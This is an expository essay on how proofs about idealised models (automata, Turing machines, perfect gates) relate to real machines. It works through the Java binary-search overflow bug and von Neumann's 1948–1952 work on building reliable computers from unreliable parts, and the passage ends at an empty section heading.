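# Limits of idealised formal models for the reliability of real computing systems

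## Ideal machines, real machines and what a proof connects

Formal verification means proving mathematically, usually with a computer checking each step, that a program or circuit meets a precise statement of what it must do. The proof is about an idealised model, a mathematical description that leaves out some of the physical behaviour of the program or circuit. The machine that eventually runs is physical. It has a temperature and a power supply, it ages, and people use it in ways its designers may not have foreseen. Mathematicians, engineers and philosophers have disagreed since the late 1940s about how much confidence in the machine a proof about the model can support, which depends largely on what the model omits.

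### Three ideal machines

The simplest of the common models is the finite automaton, a machine that is in exactly one of finitely many states and moves to another when it receives an input. Rabin and Scott defined it in *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems* (1959) by a finite set of states, a table giving the next state for every pair of state and input symbol, a starting state, and a list of the states that count as the answer "yes". Turing described an example in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). A wheel clicks round by a third of a turn every second unless someone holds it with a lever, and a lamp lights in one of the three positions. Six table entries (three positions, lever on or off) determine the wheel's every movement. The table has no entry for a wheel jammed between two positions, a worn tooth or a burnt-out lamp.

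The Turing machine adds unlimited memory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* defines it as having finitely many states and an endless tape of squares, each holding one symbol. Its current state and the symbol it is scanning completely determine what it does next. As far as anyone knows, it can carry out every calculation that follows fixed rules, so theorists use it to study what computers can do at all. Rabin and Scott thought it too general to be an accurate model of actual computers, because even for simple calculations nobody can say in advance how much tape the machine will need. Real computers have only a finite amount of memory. The model also sets no limit on time, so a calculation counts as ending even if it takes more steps than could ever be carried out in the physical universe.

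The model closest to hardware is the circuit of perfect gates. A gate takes in one or more bits and outputs another by a fixed rule; an AND gate outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1. A perfect gate follows its rule every time. Time in this model comes in numbered instants, as in the logician Alonzo Church's definition of an automaton from a 1962 lecture, quoted in Salomaa's *Myhill, Church and Others*. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an adder for 8-bit numbers, which must output (x + y) mod 256 for every pair of inputs, so that 200 + 100 gives 44. An engineer can fully verify that one property by checking all 65,536 pairs. The Boolean description leaves out timing, power consumption, heat tolerance and what happens when a gate fails. The mathematician John von Neumann took up the problem of gate failure in 1948.

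None of these models includes a user. Each takes its inputs as given and cannot represent whether they were the right ones.

Turing acknowledged that, strictly speaking, no machine jumps between definite states, since everything really moves continuously. He called it a "convenient fiction" that a light switch is always either on or off. He argued that the fiction works because digital machines lack the sensitivity of the physical world at large, where moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. Reasonably accurate knowledge of a digital machine's state now gives reasonably accurate knowledge of its state many steps later, and Turing claimed this for actual physical machines as well as ideal ones. The logician John Myhill was a little more guarded in lecture notes of 1957, which Salomaa also quotes. He described the finite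 automaton as an idealisation that combination locks and cash registers realise fairly well, and digital computers and dial telephones less well. Both men could be right, because a machine can follow its table nearly all the time and still depart from it occasionally, and questions about reliability concern those departures.

### From an intention to a running machine

Suppose somebody wants to find a number quickly in a long sorted list. They first need a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. In this case, it must return a position where the number appears, or a negative result if the number is absent. A programmer writes a program to meet the specification, and a compiler, itself a program, translates it into instructions for a particular processor. The processor carries out these instructions in an environment that includes a memory of a certain size, a power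 supply, other programs, and users who may supply an unsorted list.

Mistakes can enter at every step of the chain from intention to physical chip, and a proof usually covers only part of it. Many proofs show that the program text meets its specification. Some also cover the compiler or a circuit design. No proof can cover the intention or the chip itself, because neither is a mathematical object.

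Every verification result therefore has a conditional form:

> If the assumptions A hold, then the model M meets the specification S.

The theorem has the form A ⇒ (M ⊨ S), which means that if the assumptions A hold, the model M satisfies the specification S. For the list search, M is the program text together with rules for what each instruction does, S is the statement about positions and negative results, and A includes the condition that the list is sorted. Belief in the theorem also rests on a trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for the proof to hold but that nobody has proved. This base normally includes the program that checks the proof, which must be sound, meaning that it never accepts a false statement.

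When A is false, the theorem is still true but no longer applies, so a verified program can fail even though its proof contains no error. Concluding that a real machine will do what people want also requires that A and M describe the machine and its surroundings accurately enough, and that S captures what people wanted. Measurement, testing and conversation with users can support those claims, but proof alone cannot, because any further proof would start from another description.

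Assumptions are also easy to forget. Turing admitted that machines often surprised him because he would assume that the voltage was the same at two points, then forget the assumption by the time he ran the experiment.

### Binary search on a very large array

Binary search, a short and widely used program, illustrates the effect of a forgotten assumption. It checks the middle element of a sorted array, discards the half that cannot contain the target number, and repeats. It examines at most 31 elements of an array of 1.1 billion. The program keeps two positions, `low` and `high`, which mark the ends of the part still being searched, and computes the middle as `(low + high) / 2`, rounded down.

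Bloch (2006) reported in *Extra, Extra* that this line is wrong. Joshua Bloch had written the binary search in Java's standard library, and the mistake was there for about nine years before it broke someone's program. He found the same mistake in the binary search that Jon Bentley had proved correct and then tested in his 1986 book *Programming Pearls*. Bentley knew that binary search was hard to get right. He pointed out in the same book that the first binary search was published in 1946, but the first one that worked for arrays of every size was not published until 1962.

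Bentley's proof relied on the line setting the midpoint to the average of the two positions, rounded down. This is true for mathematical integers, but a Java `int` has 32 bits and cannot exceed 2,147,483,647 (2³¹ − 1). If the sum of the two positions is larger than that, the hardware in effect subtracts 2³², which makes the result negative.

Someone reported the bug in May 2004 to Sun, the company then behind Java, and the report, which now sits in the bug database of the OpenJDK project, contains a case with real numbers. The reporter made an array of 1,100,000,000 bytes, all zero except for a 1 at the very end, and searched for the 1. Each look lands on a zero, so `high` stays at 1,099,999,999 while `low` climbs:

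| Look | low | low + high | Correct midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1,099,999,999 | 549,999,999 |
| 2 | 550,000,000 | 1,649,999,999 | 824,999,999 |
| 3 | 825,000,000 | 1,924,999,999 | 962,499,999 |
| 4 | 962,500,000 | 2,062,499,999 | 1,031,249,999 |
| 5 | 1,031,250,000 | 2,131,249,999 | 1,065,624,999 |
| 6 | 1,065,625,000 | 2,165,624,999 | 1,082,812,499 |

The first five sums fit into 32 bits. The sixth exceeds the limit by about 18 million and wraps to −2,129,342,297. Halving that and rounding down gives −1,064,671,149, the array position in the reporter's error message. Java then stops with an error, but in C, as Bloch noted, the program accesses memory outside the array, with unpredictable results.

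The assumption that failed is that computer addition gives the mathematical sum. Anyone attempting the proof over 32-bit integers would have found the problem at once, because they would have had to show that `low + high` never exceeds 2³¹ − 1. In an array of n elements neither position can exceed n − 1, so the sum can reach 2n − 2, which stays within the limit only if n is at most 2³⁰, or 1,073,741,824. (Bloch's post puts the failures at 2³⁰ elements and above, which is one too low.) The prover can then either add "the array has at most 2³⁰ elements" to A, where users can read it, or change the line to `low + (high - low) / 2`, one of Bloch's own repairs. The difference `high - low` always fits. In the sixth look it is 34,374,999, and adding half of that, rounded down, to `low` gives the correct 1,082,812,499. With this change, the proof holds for every array that Java can index.

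Bloch concluded that programs must be tested as well as proved correct. That is sound advice, but testing had also missed this bug. Bentley had tested his version, but an array of a billion elements was inconceivable in the 1980s. Even after the bug was fixed, Buchholz wrote in its test file, *Big.java*, that a proper test "requires too much memory" and suggested running it with 25 gigabytes on a really big machine. For this bug, a proof over a better model would have taken fewer resources than the test.

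Bloch's proposed repair for C and C++ also relied on the wrong model. It added two signed numbers and depended on the sum wrapping round if it overflowed. Many machines do this, but the C standard leaves the result undefined. Bloch corrected the repair in February 2008, after Antoine Trux of Nokia pointed out the problem.

### Faults and gaps

Academia Sinica's *A Survey of Binary Search* notes that programmers have since argued over whether the bug belongs to the algorithm or to the integer type. The algorithm is correct for mathematical integers, and 32-bit addition wraps round as its designers intended. The mistake was to combine them. This is a design fault, which is an error in a program or circuit design that is present in every copy. A second, identical computer running the same search as a check would therefore have produced the same −1,064,671,149.

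A second computer does help against a physical fault, which is a lasting or momentary departure of the hardware from its intended behaviour. If a stray particle had flipped one bit of `low` in one machine's memory, the two machines would very probably have given different answers, revealing the fault. Turing called such events errors of functioning. He observed that the "abstract machines" of philosophical discussion cannot make them by definition, because they are "mathematical fictions rather than physical objects".

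Faults are in the system, but there can also be problems with a proof about that system. Two of these are the "model gap" and the "requirement gap", terms slightly adapted from Krentsel and colleagues. The model gap is the difference between the model used in a proof and the real system with its surroundings. Bentley's proof had a model gap because its integers had no upper limit, and the design fault went unnoticed for twenty years as a result. A physical fault can be missed in the same way if the model contains only perfect hardware. Including failing parts in the model can narrow the gap. For example, one can prove that a circuit gives the right output as long as no more than one of its components has failed, although "no more than one" is then itself an assumption.

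The requirement gap is the difference between the written specification and what people wanted. Binary search has a small one even after the repair. If an array consists of the same number three times, a search for that number checks the middle position first and returns it. This satisfies the specification, which requires only some position that holds the number. A caller who wanted the first of the three gets the wrong answer from a correct program on a flawless machine, and no improvement to the hardware model would reveal the mistake.

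### The halting problem

No single method can decide, for every program and every input, whether the run will ever end. People sometimes take the limits of verification to follow from this theorem of Turing's, known as the halting problem result. Turing described a close relative of it in his 1950 paper. Any given machine will give a wrong answer, or none at all, to some questions about a suitably described machine, such as whether that machine will ever answer "yes" to anything.

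This limits what anyone can decide within a model that has unlimited memory. Turing stated the result for a digital computer of infinite capacity. For finite automata, however, Rabin and Scott gave algorithms that decide whether an automaton accepts any input, whether it accepts infinitely many, and whether two automata accept the same inputs. Halting is also decidable for a finite machine that runs without outside input, because a machine with n states that has not stopped after n steps must have returned to an earlier state and will loop forever. This method is useless in practice for all but tiny machines. By Turing's count, the Manchester computer of 1950 already had about 2 to the power of 165,000 states.

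The theorem also does not rule out proofs about particular programs. For example, binary search always terminates when it computes with mathematical integers, because each step removes at least the middle element from the part still being searched.

Engineers' doubts about verified systems would remain even if the halting problem had a solution. A method that could settle any question about programs that work on mathematical integers would have passed Bentley's binary search as correct, but the 2004 search through 1.1 billion bytes would still have stopped at position −1,064,671,149. Finding out whether `int` in a real computer behaves like a mathematical integer requires examining the computer or an accurate description of it.

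## Von Neumann's 1948 critique of formal logic as a theory of computers

On 20 September 1948 John von Neumann spoke at the Hixon Symposium in Pasadena, a meeting of psychologists, physiologists and others about how the brain controls behaviour. He was then working on the design of electronic computers, and he compared them with nervous systems, calling both "automata". In the printed version of the talk, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, he argued that formal logic in its existing state could not serve as a theory of either. He expected the missing theory to be essentially logical, but it would have to deal with long calculations and with parts that fail, both of which logicians had so far ignored.

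### What axioms about parts leave open

Von Neumann divided the study of any very complicated system into two problems. The first is how the elementary parts work, which for the brain means the physics and chemistry of nerve cells. The second is how the parts act together. Mathematicians prefer the second problem, and they avoid the first by laying down axioms. These axioms define each part, such as a perfect gate, as a black box that gives a fixed response to each stimulus.

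He warned that this has a drawback. Working out the consequences of the axioms can show that they are convenient and that their effects resemble reality, but he thought it "possibly not even a very effective method" for finding out whether they are true. People have to measure the parts to find that out. In the notation A ⇒ (M ⊨ S), reasoning from A does not test A. Bentley's proof, for instance, could not have revealed that a computer's integers have an upper limit.

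Engineers treated vacuum tubes and relays, the switches in the computers of the day, as either on or off. Von Neumann pointed out that both are complicated continuous mechanisms that behave this way only under particular conditions. He therefore proposed to call a part all-or-none if it behaves this way under the conditions in which the machine normally uses it. He admitted that words like "normally" bring in judgements about what a part is for, and that he saw no way to avoid relying on common sense. Turing's "convenient fiction" about the light switch also holds only within an operating range, and somebody has to keep the machine inside that range.

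Machine arithmetic also departs from exact arithmetic when every component works. The product of two 10-digit numbers can have 20 digits, and a 10-digit machine has to drop half of them. A proof that a formula is right for exact numbers does not cover the resulting rounding errors. In the discussion after the talk, von Neumann estimated their effect on a problem with 100 million multiplications. The errors partly cancel, so the total grows roughly with the square root of their number and comes to about 10,000 times a single error. For an answer good to one part in ten, each multiplication must be good to one part in 100,000. In practice he thought that eight to ten decimal places were the minimum, because later steps often magnify earlier errors.

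### Counting the steps

Von Neumann said that logicians care whether a result takes a finite number of steps, but hardly ever how many. To them, a proof is just as good if it would take longer than the lifetime of the universe to finish. By that standard, the halting test for finite machines is satisfactory.

Von Neumann gave two reasons why the number of steps in a calculation matters for a machine. First, people build computers to deliver results within a certain time, so the number of steps would matter even if the hardware never failed. Second, every operation has a small probability of failing, so a calculation becomes less reliable as it gets longer, and a long enough one will almost certainly contain a fault.

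Von Neumann estimated that a fast computer working on a typical problem might have to perform as many as 10¹² operations, so the probability of error in each must be small compared with 10⁻¹². Engineers at the time considered a telephone relay acceptable if it failed once in 10⁸ operations and excellent if it failed once in 10⁹.

The chance of a faultless run follows from these numbers. If each operation fails with probability p, it succeeds with probability 1 − p, and n independent operations all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For very small p this is almost exactly e^(−np), where np is the average number of faults per run. With n = 10¹²:

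| Fault probability per operation | Average faults per run | Chance of a faultless run |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ (acceptable relay) | 10,000 | about 10⁻⁴³⁴³ |
| 10⁻⁹ (excellent relay) | 1,000 | about 10⁻⁴³⁴ |
| 10⁻¹² | 1 | 37% |
| 10⁻¹³ | 0.1 | 90% |

Von Neumann asked for a failure rate well below 10⁻¹² because at exactly 10⁻¹², as the third row shows, nearly two runs in three contain a fault. Even parts ten thousand times better than an excellent relay would cause a fault in one run in ten. He called the required reliability higher than good industrial practice, though not prohibitively so, and did not expect engineers to exceed it by much.

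The calculation assumes that any fault ruins the answer. Von Neumann conceded that this was not quite true and guessed that a fault would ruin the answer in nearly 30 per cent of steps. Counting only those steps raises the excellent relay's chance of a correct answer to about 10⁻¹³⁰, which is still negligible, and the chance at a fault rate of 10⁻¹³ per step to 97 per cent. The other assumption, that faults are independent, is more doubtful. A worn part that has failed once is likely to fail again soon, so real faults come in clusters. For the same average number of faults, clustering leaves more runs with none, so the table to that extent understates the chance of a correct answer.

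Proving a program correct does not change the figures in the table. A proved program running on parts that fail once in 10⁹ operations has the same negligible chance of completing 10¹² operations without a failure as a correct but unproved program.

### Probability and thermodynamics

Von Neumann also criticised the mathematics of formal logic. Logic deals in rigid yes-or-no concepts, which he thought made it one of the most intractable parts of mathematics. It has to rely on combinatorics, the study of how separate things can be arranged and counted. It has very little contact with analysis, the mathematics of continuous quantities that grew out of calculus, which he considered the most successful branch of mathematics. He thought a theory of digital machines would not inherit this weakness, because the machines' parts are fallible and the probability of a fault is a continuous quantity.

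The estimate above supports von Neumann's critique. Counting only which operations fail, a run of 10¹² operations can go wrong in 2^(10¹²) − 1 different ways. That is too many to check one by one, but the formula e^(−np) can be evaluated from the product np alone.

Von Neumann expected the new theory to move towards thermodynamics, particularly Ludwig Boltzmann's form of it, which derives the behaviour of a gas from the statistics of its molecules. He only hinted at this at Pasadena, but returned to it in five lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949. His former collaborator Arthur Burks edited the lectures after von Neumann's death and published them as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (von Neumann, 1966). The recording has not survived and the transcript had gaps, so much of the wording is Burks's reconstruction.

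At Illinois von Neumann said that nobody can in practice imagine a completely reliable automaton. The axioms should therefore state that one event follows from two others with a certain probability, and that something else follows with another, never that an event simply follows. A verification theorem based on such axioms would conclude only that the model M meets the specification S with at least a given probability, which would depend on measured fault rates for the parts. He also insisted that it is meaningless to call an automaton reliable without describing its surroundings. A human being, for example, is well equipped to survive on the surface of the earth but not at the bottom of the ocean.

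Von Neumann got less from the link with thermodynamics than he hoped. It gave him a lower limit on the energy that a computation needs, but no way to calculate a fault rate from it. He calculated that a choice between two alternatives must use at least about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ erg at room temperature (an erg is a ten-millionth of a joule). He estimated that a nerve cell uses about 3 × 10⁻³ erg for such a choice, a hundred billion times the minimum, and a vacuum tube about 600 erg. He did not know why the nerve cell uses so much more than the minimum, but suspected that the excess had something to do with making the operation reliable.

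### Stopping at an error or carrying on

Von Neumann estimated that about 10²⁰ nerve firings occur in a human lifetime, during which nobody replaces faulty nerve cells from outside. He concluded that organisms must be able to detect malfunctions, limit their effects, and correct or block off the faulty parts at leisure. Computer engineers instead designed their machines to make any error as conspicuous as possible, then stopped the machine and looked for the broken part.

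The Illinois lectures estimate how reliable the components of computers and brains would have to be, assuming that a single failure brings down the whole system. Von Neumann took a computer with 5,000 tubes, each switching 100,000 times a second, and asked for about seven hours between errors on average. This requires a fault probability of 10⁻¹³ per switching. For 10¹⁰ neurons, each firing ten times a second for sixty years, the required probability is 0.5 × 10⁻²⁰ per firing. He thought that tubes fell short of their target and that neurons probably did as well. Since people live for sixty years, the assumption must be false for brains. He said that a living organism that had to catch and correct every error would not run for a millisecond. This is plausible on his own numbers, because the brain's neurons fire about 10⁸ times in a millisecond and, at the fault rate of an acceptable relay,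 would produce about one fault in that time.

Engineers had reasons for the attitude that von Neumann called "overcaution, generated by ignorance". A computer with one malfunction was likely to get worse, and their methods for finding faults mostly relied on there being only one, which he called the single-error principle. With a single fault among 5,000 tubes, an engineer can test one half of the machine, and if that half is sound, the fault is in the other. Repeating this isolates the tube in at most 13 tests. If there are two faults, finding one in the first half does not show whether the second half is sound, and with many faults the search becomes hopeless.

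That criticism seems a little harsh, because hiding an error helps only if the error is harmless. Anyone who depends on the answer is better off with a stopped machine than with a wrong digit that nobody notices. Making errors harmless also requires redundancy, meaning more signals than the message strictly needs, as von Neumann's example of notation shows. Nerves transmit a quantity such as blood pressure by the frequency of their pulses, which is a kind of counting. Sending the number 1,000,000 by counting takes a million pulses, and losing one of them gives 999,999. Sending it in binary takes only 20 digits, but losing the first gives 475,712.

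In the discussion, von Neumann calculated how redundancy could make computers more reliable. A machine with a fault probability of 10⁻¹⁰ per operation makes about 100 errors in a problem that takes 10¹² operations, so it is useless. He considered connecting three such machines, comparing their results after every operation, and letting all three continue with the majority value. This arrangement fails only if two machines err in the same operation. There are three possible pairs, so the probability of failure is 3 × 10⁻²⁰ per operation and 3 × 10⁻⁸ over the whole problem, or about one chance in 33 million.

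The improvement is enormous, but the calculation leaves out the equipment that compares the machines' results. Von Neumann had just warned that a second machine checking the first would make errors too, and that adding a third and a fourth merely shifts the problem. His 1952 error theory allowed for failures in the voting parts as well. The calculation also applies only to independent physical faults, since all three machines would share any design fault.

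The biologist Paul Weiss objected that a designer cannot provide for disturbances that nobody has foreseen, whereas nervous systems cope with them all the time. Von Neumann replied that a designer needs to foresee only the general character of errors. If a circuit works as long as no resistor in it drifts more than 10 per cent from its design value, it will survive any disturbance that keeps the resistors within that limit, whatever its cause. This is probably the most useful idea in the discussion for anyone who wants to prove something about a physical machine. The 10 per cent limit goes into the assumptions A, and the proof then covers disturbances that its author never thought of. Engineers still have to measure whether the resistors stay within the limit.

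### Turing on checking a program

In June 1949, nine months after the Hixon talk, Turing presented a three-page paper called *Checking a Large Routine* at a computing conference in Cambridge. He was concerned with design faults and asked how to make sure that a program is right. A long addition is easier to check if the carries are written down, because several people can then check one column each. Turing suggested that programmers similarly state, at various points in the program, what must be true of the stored numbers there, so that a checker can confirm each statement separately and the correctness of the whole program follows.

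He demonstrated this on a program that computes the factorial of n (the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n) by repeated addition. He also showed that the program must end, by giving the checker a whole number, calculated from the program's current position and counters, that gets smaller at every step and cannot fall below zero.

Von Neumann's complaint applies exactly to this second proof. For n = 10, the program needs only 45 additions, but Turing's number starts at about 10²⁵, and a machine taking a million steps a second would need more than 300 billion years to count down from there. The argument proves that the calculation is finite but is useless for estimating its length. Turing's method could give a better estimate with a better choice of number, so the fault lies in the question he set himself.

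His method also assumes that the hardware carries out every instruction correctly, while von Neumann's estimate assumes that the program is correct. Getting a correct answer after 10¹² operations requires both assumptions to hold, and evidence for one does not support the other.

In his 1950 paper Turing added another distinction, between errors of functioning and errors of conclusion. Errors of functioning are physical faults. Errors of conclusion arise only when someone attaches a meaning to a machine's output and the output, so understood, is false. A machine in perfect order could type "0 = 1" over and over. Turing also imagined a machine that draws conclusions from evidence by scientific induction, a method that can be expected to give wrong results occasionally. Better relays or a careful check of the program would not remove these errors, because the machine would be working as designed.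 The difficulty would be in specifying exactly what it should do.

### Things with no shorter description

The factorial can be specified in one line, but von Neumann doubted that every task can be. This part of his lecture does not depend on faults. He began with a theorem by the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts about networks of idealised neurons, each of which fires or stays silent according to a simple rule. They had shown that such a network can produce any behaviour that can be described completely and unambiguously in a finite number of words. This refuted the claim that no mechanism could do what brains do, but it left open whether everything brains do can be described this way.

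The ability to recognise a triangle is hard to describe completely. A figure with three straight sides is easy to describe, but people also recognise triangles that have curved sides or gaps, and some that consist only of shading. Each case makes the description longer, and it becomes vague about borderline cases. Recognising triangles is a tiny part of what von Neumann called "visual analogy", the general ability to see that two things look alike. He thought the simplest complete description of this ability might be the wiring of the visual part of the brain. At Illinois he estimated the size of that description at about two billion switching elements. He also generalised the idea into a rule that describing what a simple automaton does is easier than building it, but that for very complicated automata building may be easier.

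This would be a serious obstacle for verification. A proof compares a model M with a specification S, and the comparison is informative because people can read S and judge whether it is what they want. If the shortest complete S is the wiring diagram, the proof compares the machine with a copy of itself. It would show whether the factory had followed the diagram, but not whether the machine sees well.

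Von Neumann presented the argument as a possibility. He weakened it in the discussion, when the physiologist Ralph Gerard asked whether there was a catch in requiring a description in words. Von Neumann answered that people could quite likely describe the outwardly visible functions of the nervous system within 10 or 20 years, but that a network drawn up from that description might be too large for the physical universe. Such a description could still serve as a specification, though it would be useless as a blueprint.

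At Illinois, von Neumann claimed support from a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel, though he admitted that he was "twisting" it a little. He said that a description of an object is at a higher logical level than the object and infinitely longer. Burks could find no such theorem. The closest he knew of, a 1936 result about the lengths of proofs, seemed to conflict with this claim, since moving to a higher level made proofs shorter. Burks wrote to Gödel and printed the reply in his edition of von Neumann.

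Gödel said he was only guessing, but he thought von Neumann meant the theorem that truth in a formal language cannot be defined within that language. The theorem shows that describing what a mechanism does may require new and more abstract concepts than describing the mechanism itself. It does not settle how many symbols the description needs, and Gödel agreed with Burks that the description of the behaviour might well be the shorter of the two. He suggested a better basis for von Neumann's claim, the universal Turing machine, which can imitate every other Turing machine. It has a short finite description, but no procedure can predict everything it will do, so a complete account of its behaviour would have to list infinitely many cases. Gödel regarded this as the limiting case of what von Neumann suspected of large finite machines. The argument counts only descriptions from which one can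 always work out what the machine will do, and because it assumes unlimited memory, it proves nothing about any particular brain.

A simple counting argument gives the idea firmer support. A rule that answers yes or no to every picture made of k black or white dots must cover 2ᵏ pictures, so a full table of its answers takes 2ᵏ bits. There are far fewer short descriptions than long tables, and fewer than one table in 500 has a description at least ten bits shorter than itself. Most behaviours therefore have no description much shorter than their table. The brain, however, is clearly an exception. A table for pictures of just 100 dots would have about 10³⁰ entries, and people deal with much richer pictures using some 10¹⁰ neurons, so the brain's wiring is already far shorter than the table. Counting cannot show whether a still shorter description exists, and von Neumann did not answer that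 question either.

His argument also applies only to complete specifications. A partial requirement, such as that a program must never write outside its own memory, takes one line however complicated the program is, and someone can prove that the program meets it without knowing what the program is for. Researchers who later tried to verify image-recognition systems had to work with such partial requirements, because nobody could fully define what counts as a picture of a cat.

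## Building reliable computers from unreliable parts, from 1952

In his five lectures at the California Institute of Technology, *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, von Neumann (1952) expressed his doubts about formal logic mathematically. He treated faults as part of a machine's design, as important as its logic, and asked how often the parts can fail before no arrangement of them gives a useful answer.

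Some of the stimulus came from the physicists Keith Brueckner and Murray Gell-Mann, who were trying to design a reliable computer out of very unreliable vacuum tubes. Von Neumann spent a day or so with them as a paid consultant. Gell-Mann recalled in a 1997 interview (Web of Stories, *Trying to make a reliable computer out of unreliable parts*) that they planned to do every calculation three times, take a majority vote, and repeat this over and over. Von Neumann thanked both men in print, though Gell-Mann thought he had credited them only with the voting device, not the general idea.

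### A memory that forgets

Von Neumann began with the simplest assumption about faults, which is that every gate gives the wrong output with the same probability ε at every operation, regardless of what else is happening in the machine. He could take ε to be below 1/2, because a gate that is wrong more often than right can be used as a gate for the opposite function, with error probability 1 − ε.

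His first example was a memory cell, a gate whose output feeds back into its own input, so that once something switches it on it keeps itself on. Let ρₛ be the probability that the cell is still on after s cycles. It will be on after the next cycle if it was on and the gate worked, or if it was off and the gate failed:

> ρₛ₊₁ = (1 − ε)ρₛ + ε(1 − ρₛ)

Subtracting 1/2 from both sides gives ρₛ₊₁ − 1/2 = (1 − 2ε)(ρₛ − 1/2). Each cycle multiplies the cell's advantage over a coin toss by 1 − 2ε, so a cell that starts in the on state has ρₛ = 1/2 + (1 − 2ε)ˢ/2 after s cycles.

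With ε = 0.005 the factor is 0.99. After 100 cycles the advantage is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent, of its original size, and the cell is right with probability 0.68. This is slightly higher than the 0.61 probability of no fault in 100 cycles, because a second fault can undo the first. After 500 cycles the probability that the cell is right is 0.503. Von Neumann described the outcome as irrelevance rather than error, because the cell's state no longer depends on what was stored in it.

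### Voting with unreliable voters

To stop the decay, something must restore the advantage faster than faults wear it down. Von Neumann used the majority gate, which has three inputs and outputs whatever at least two of them agree on. Suppose that three copies of a circuit feed it the same message and that each copy is wrong, independently, with probability η. At least two are wrong with probability 3η²(1 − η) + η³, which is 3η² − 2η³. The gate's output is then wrong if the majority is wrong and the gate works, or if the majority is right and the gate fails. Adding these cases gives the new error probability:

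> η′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

The next table shows how often a signal that starts out wrong 20 per cent of the time is wrong after each round of tripling and voting, for three levels of gate reliability.

| Gate failure rate ε | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10.8% | 3.7% | 0.9% | 0.52% | 0.51% |
| 5% | 14.4% | 10.0% | 7.5% | 6.5% | 5.9% |
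| 20% | 26.2% | 30.2% | 33.1% | 35.4% | 50% |

Voting helps with the first two kinds of gate and does harm with the third. The dividing line follows from writing η as 1/2 − d, where d is again the advantage over a coin toss. In these terms the formula becomes

> d′ = (1 − 2ε)(3d/2 − 2d³)

For small d, the vote multiplies the advantage by 3/2 and the gate's own faults multiply it by 1 − 2ε. The product of these factors exceeds 1 only if ε is below 1/6. At 1/6 or above, the advantage shrinks in every round from any starting point, because the −2d³ term reduces it further, and the signal decays to a coin toss just as the memory cell did. Below 1/6, any signal that starts out better than a coin toss settles at the level where d′ = d, which is d = ½√((1 − 6ε)/(1 − 2ε)). This corresponds to an error probability of about ε + 3ε² when ε is small.

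This calculation covers only a gate whose three inputs should all agree. Gates that do the computing combine different messages, and one wrong input may be enough to make the output wrong. If each input is wrong with probability η, the output can be wrong with probability up to ε + 3η. Von Neumann therefore put a round of voting before each computing step and required that the two together not increase the error. This is possible only if ε is below 0.0073. He did not consider that number very significant, since a designer could vote more than once per step, but he regarded 1/6 as essential.

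Tripling also requires an enormous number of gates, because adding one step to the longest chain of operations means making three copies of everything before it. A chain of µ steps needs about 3^µ gates. For µ = 160, which von Neumann did not consider excessive, that is 2 × 10⁷⁶, somewhat more than the estimated number of electrons in the universe. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, judged the scheme to be "only of logical importance" in *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory* (1958), a review he wrote after von Neumann's death.

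The other drawback is that the answer always comes out of one last gate, which fails with probability ε. Copying before that gate cannot correct its mistakes. Shannon likened this to the problem of who will watch the watchman. The same problem undermines von Neumann's 1948 estimate for three machines with a majority vote, because a voter that fails as often as each machine would raise the fault rate from 3 × 10⁻²⁰ back to about 10⁻¹⁰.

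### Bundles of lines

Von Neumann removed the dependence on a single last gate by changing what counts as an output. In his second scheme, multiplexing, a message travels on a bundle of N parallel lines, so one failed gate spoils only one line out of thousands. The designer picks a tolerance, and 7 per cent turned out best. At that tolerance, the bundle means "yes" if at least 93 per cent of the lines are active and "no" if at most 7 per cent are. Anything in between counts as a malfunction.

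Each gate of the original circuit becomes N gates, and each of these takes one line from every incoming bundle. Errors can still add up. Suppose three bundles of five lines enter a majority stage, two with four active lines each and the third with none. If the inactive lines in the first two bundles are in different positions, only three output lines are active, so the share of active lines falls from 80 to 60 per cent. A restoring stage therefore follows, in which each majority gate takes three lines from the same bundle. With perfect gates, this stage reduces the share of wrong lines in a bundle from 10 per cent to 2.8 per cent, and a second such stage reduces it to 0.2 per cent. Von Neumann compared this to electrical circuits in which some tubes do the logic and others only amplify.

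The restoring stage works only if the errors are scattered at random among the lines. Each of its gates splits its output into three lines that always agree, so the wiring must send these three to different gates in the next stage. Otherwise errors can persist from one stage to the next. Von Neumann suggested a fixed way of shuffling the lines and thought it plausible that this would be enough, but he did not prove it.

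To calculate numerical results, he switched to circuits made entirely of NAND gates (he called them Sheffer strokes), which output 0 only when both inputs are 1 and are enough to build any circuit. The probability that a gate fails, ε, must be below 0.0107. At or above that limit, the risk of malfunction stays above a fixed level however thick the bundles are. Below it, the risk falls very fast as the bundles get thicker. At ε = 0.005, a bundle of 1,000 lines malfunctions in about 3 per cent of operations, and one of 10,000 lines about three times in ten billion.

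Von Neumann's main example was a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each switching once every 5 microseconds, that should run for eight hours between errors. The tubes switch 1.4 × 10¹³ times in eight hours, so the risk of error per operation must be about 7 × 10⁻¹⁴, which requires bundles of about 14,000 lines. Michael Godfrey, who edited the lectures in 2010, found that von Neumann's table of probabilities does not quite fit his formula and is up to nearly five times too optimistic. The discrepancy hardly matters here, because recalculating from the formula gives about 14,200 lines.

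The scheme still needs far fewer components than repeated tripling for any long calculation, because the bundle size grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations. Doubling the length of the calculation adds about 350 lines to each bundle. In von Neumann's example, 25 per cent more lines made the machine 1,600 times more reliable. But the full construction needs 3N gates for every original one, so his 2,500-tube machine would need about 105 million tubes. He called this impractical for the technology of the day, though not necessarily for nerve cells. A brain with 10¹³ basic elements that made one serious error in 10,000 years would need bundles of about 28,000 lines. He did not claim that brains work this way, and warned that "it is dangerous to identify the real physical (or biological) world with the models".

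Multiplexing does not entirely remove the need for reliable parts, because the lamp or relay that turns 14,000 lines into a single yes or no is itself one device that can fail. The designer is still much better off, needing one very good part at the machine's output instead of thousands inside it.

### Relays, cells and exact limits

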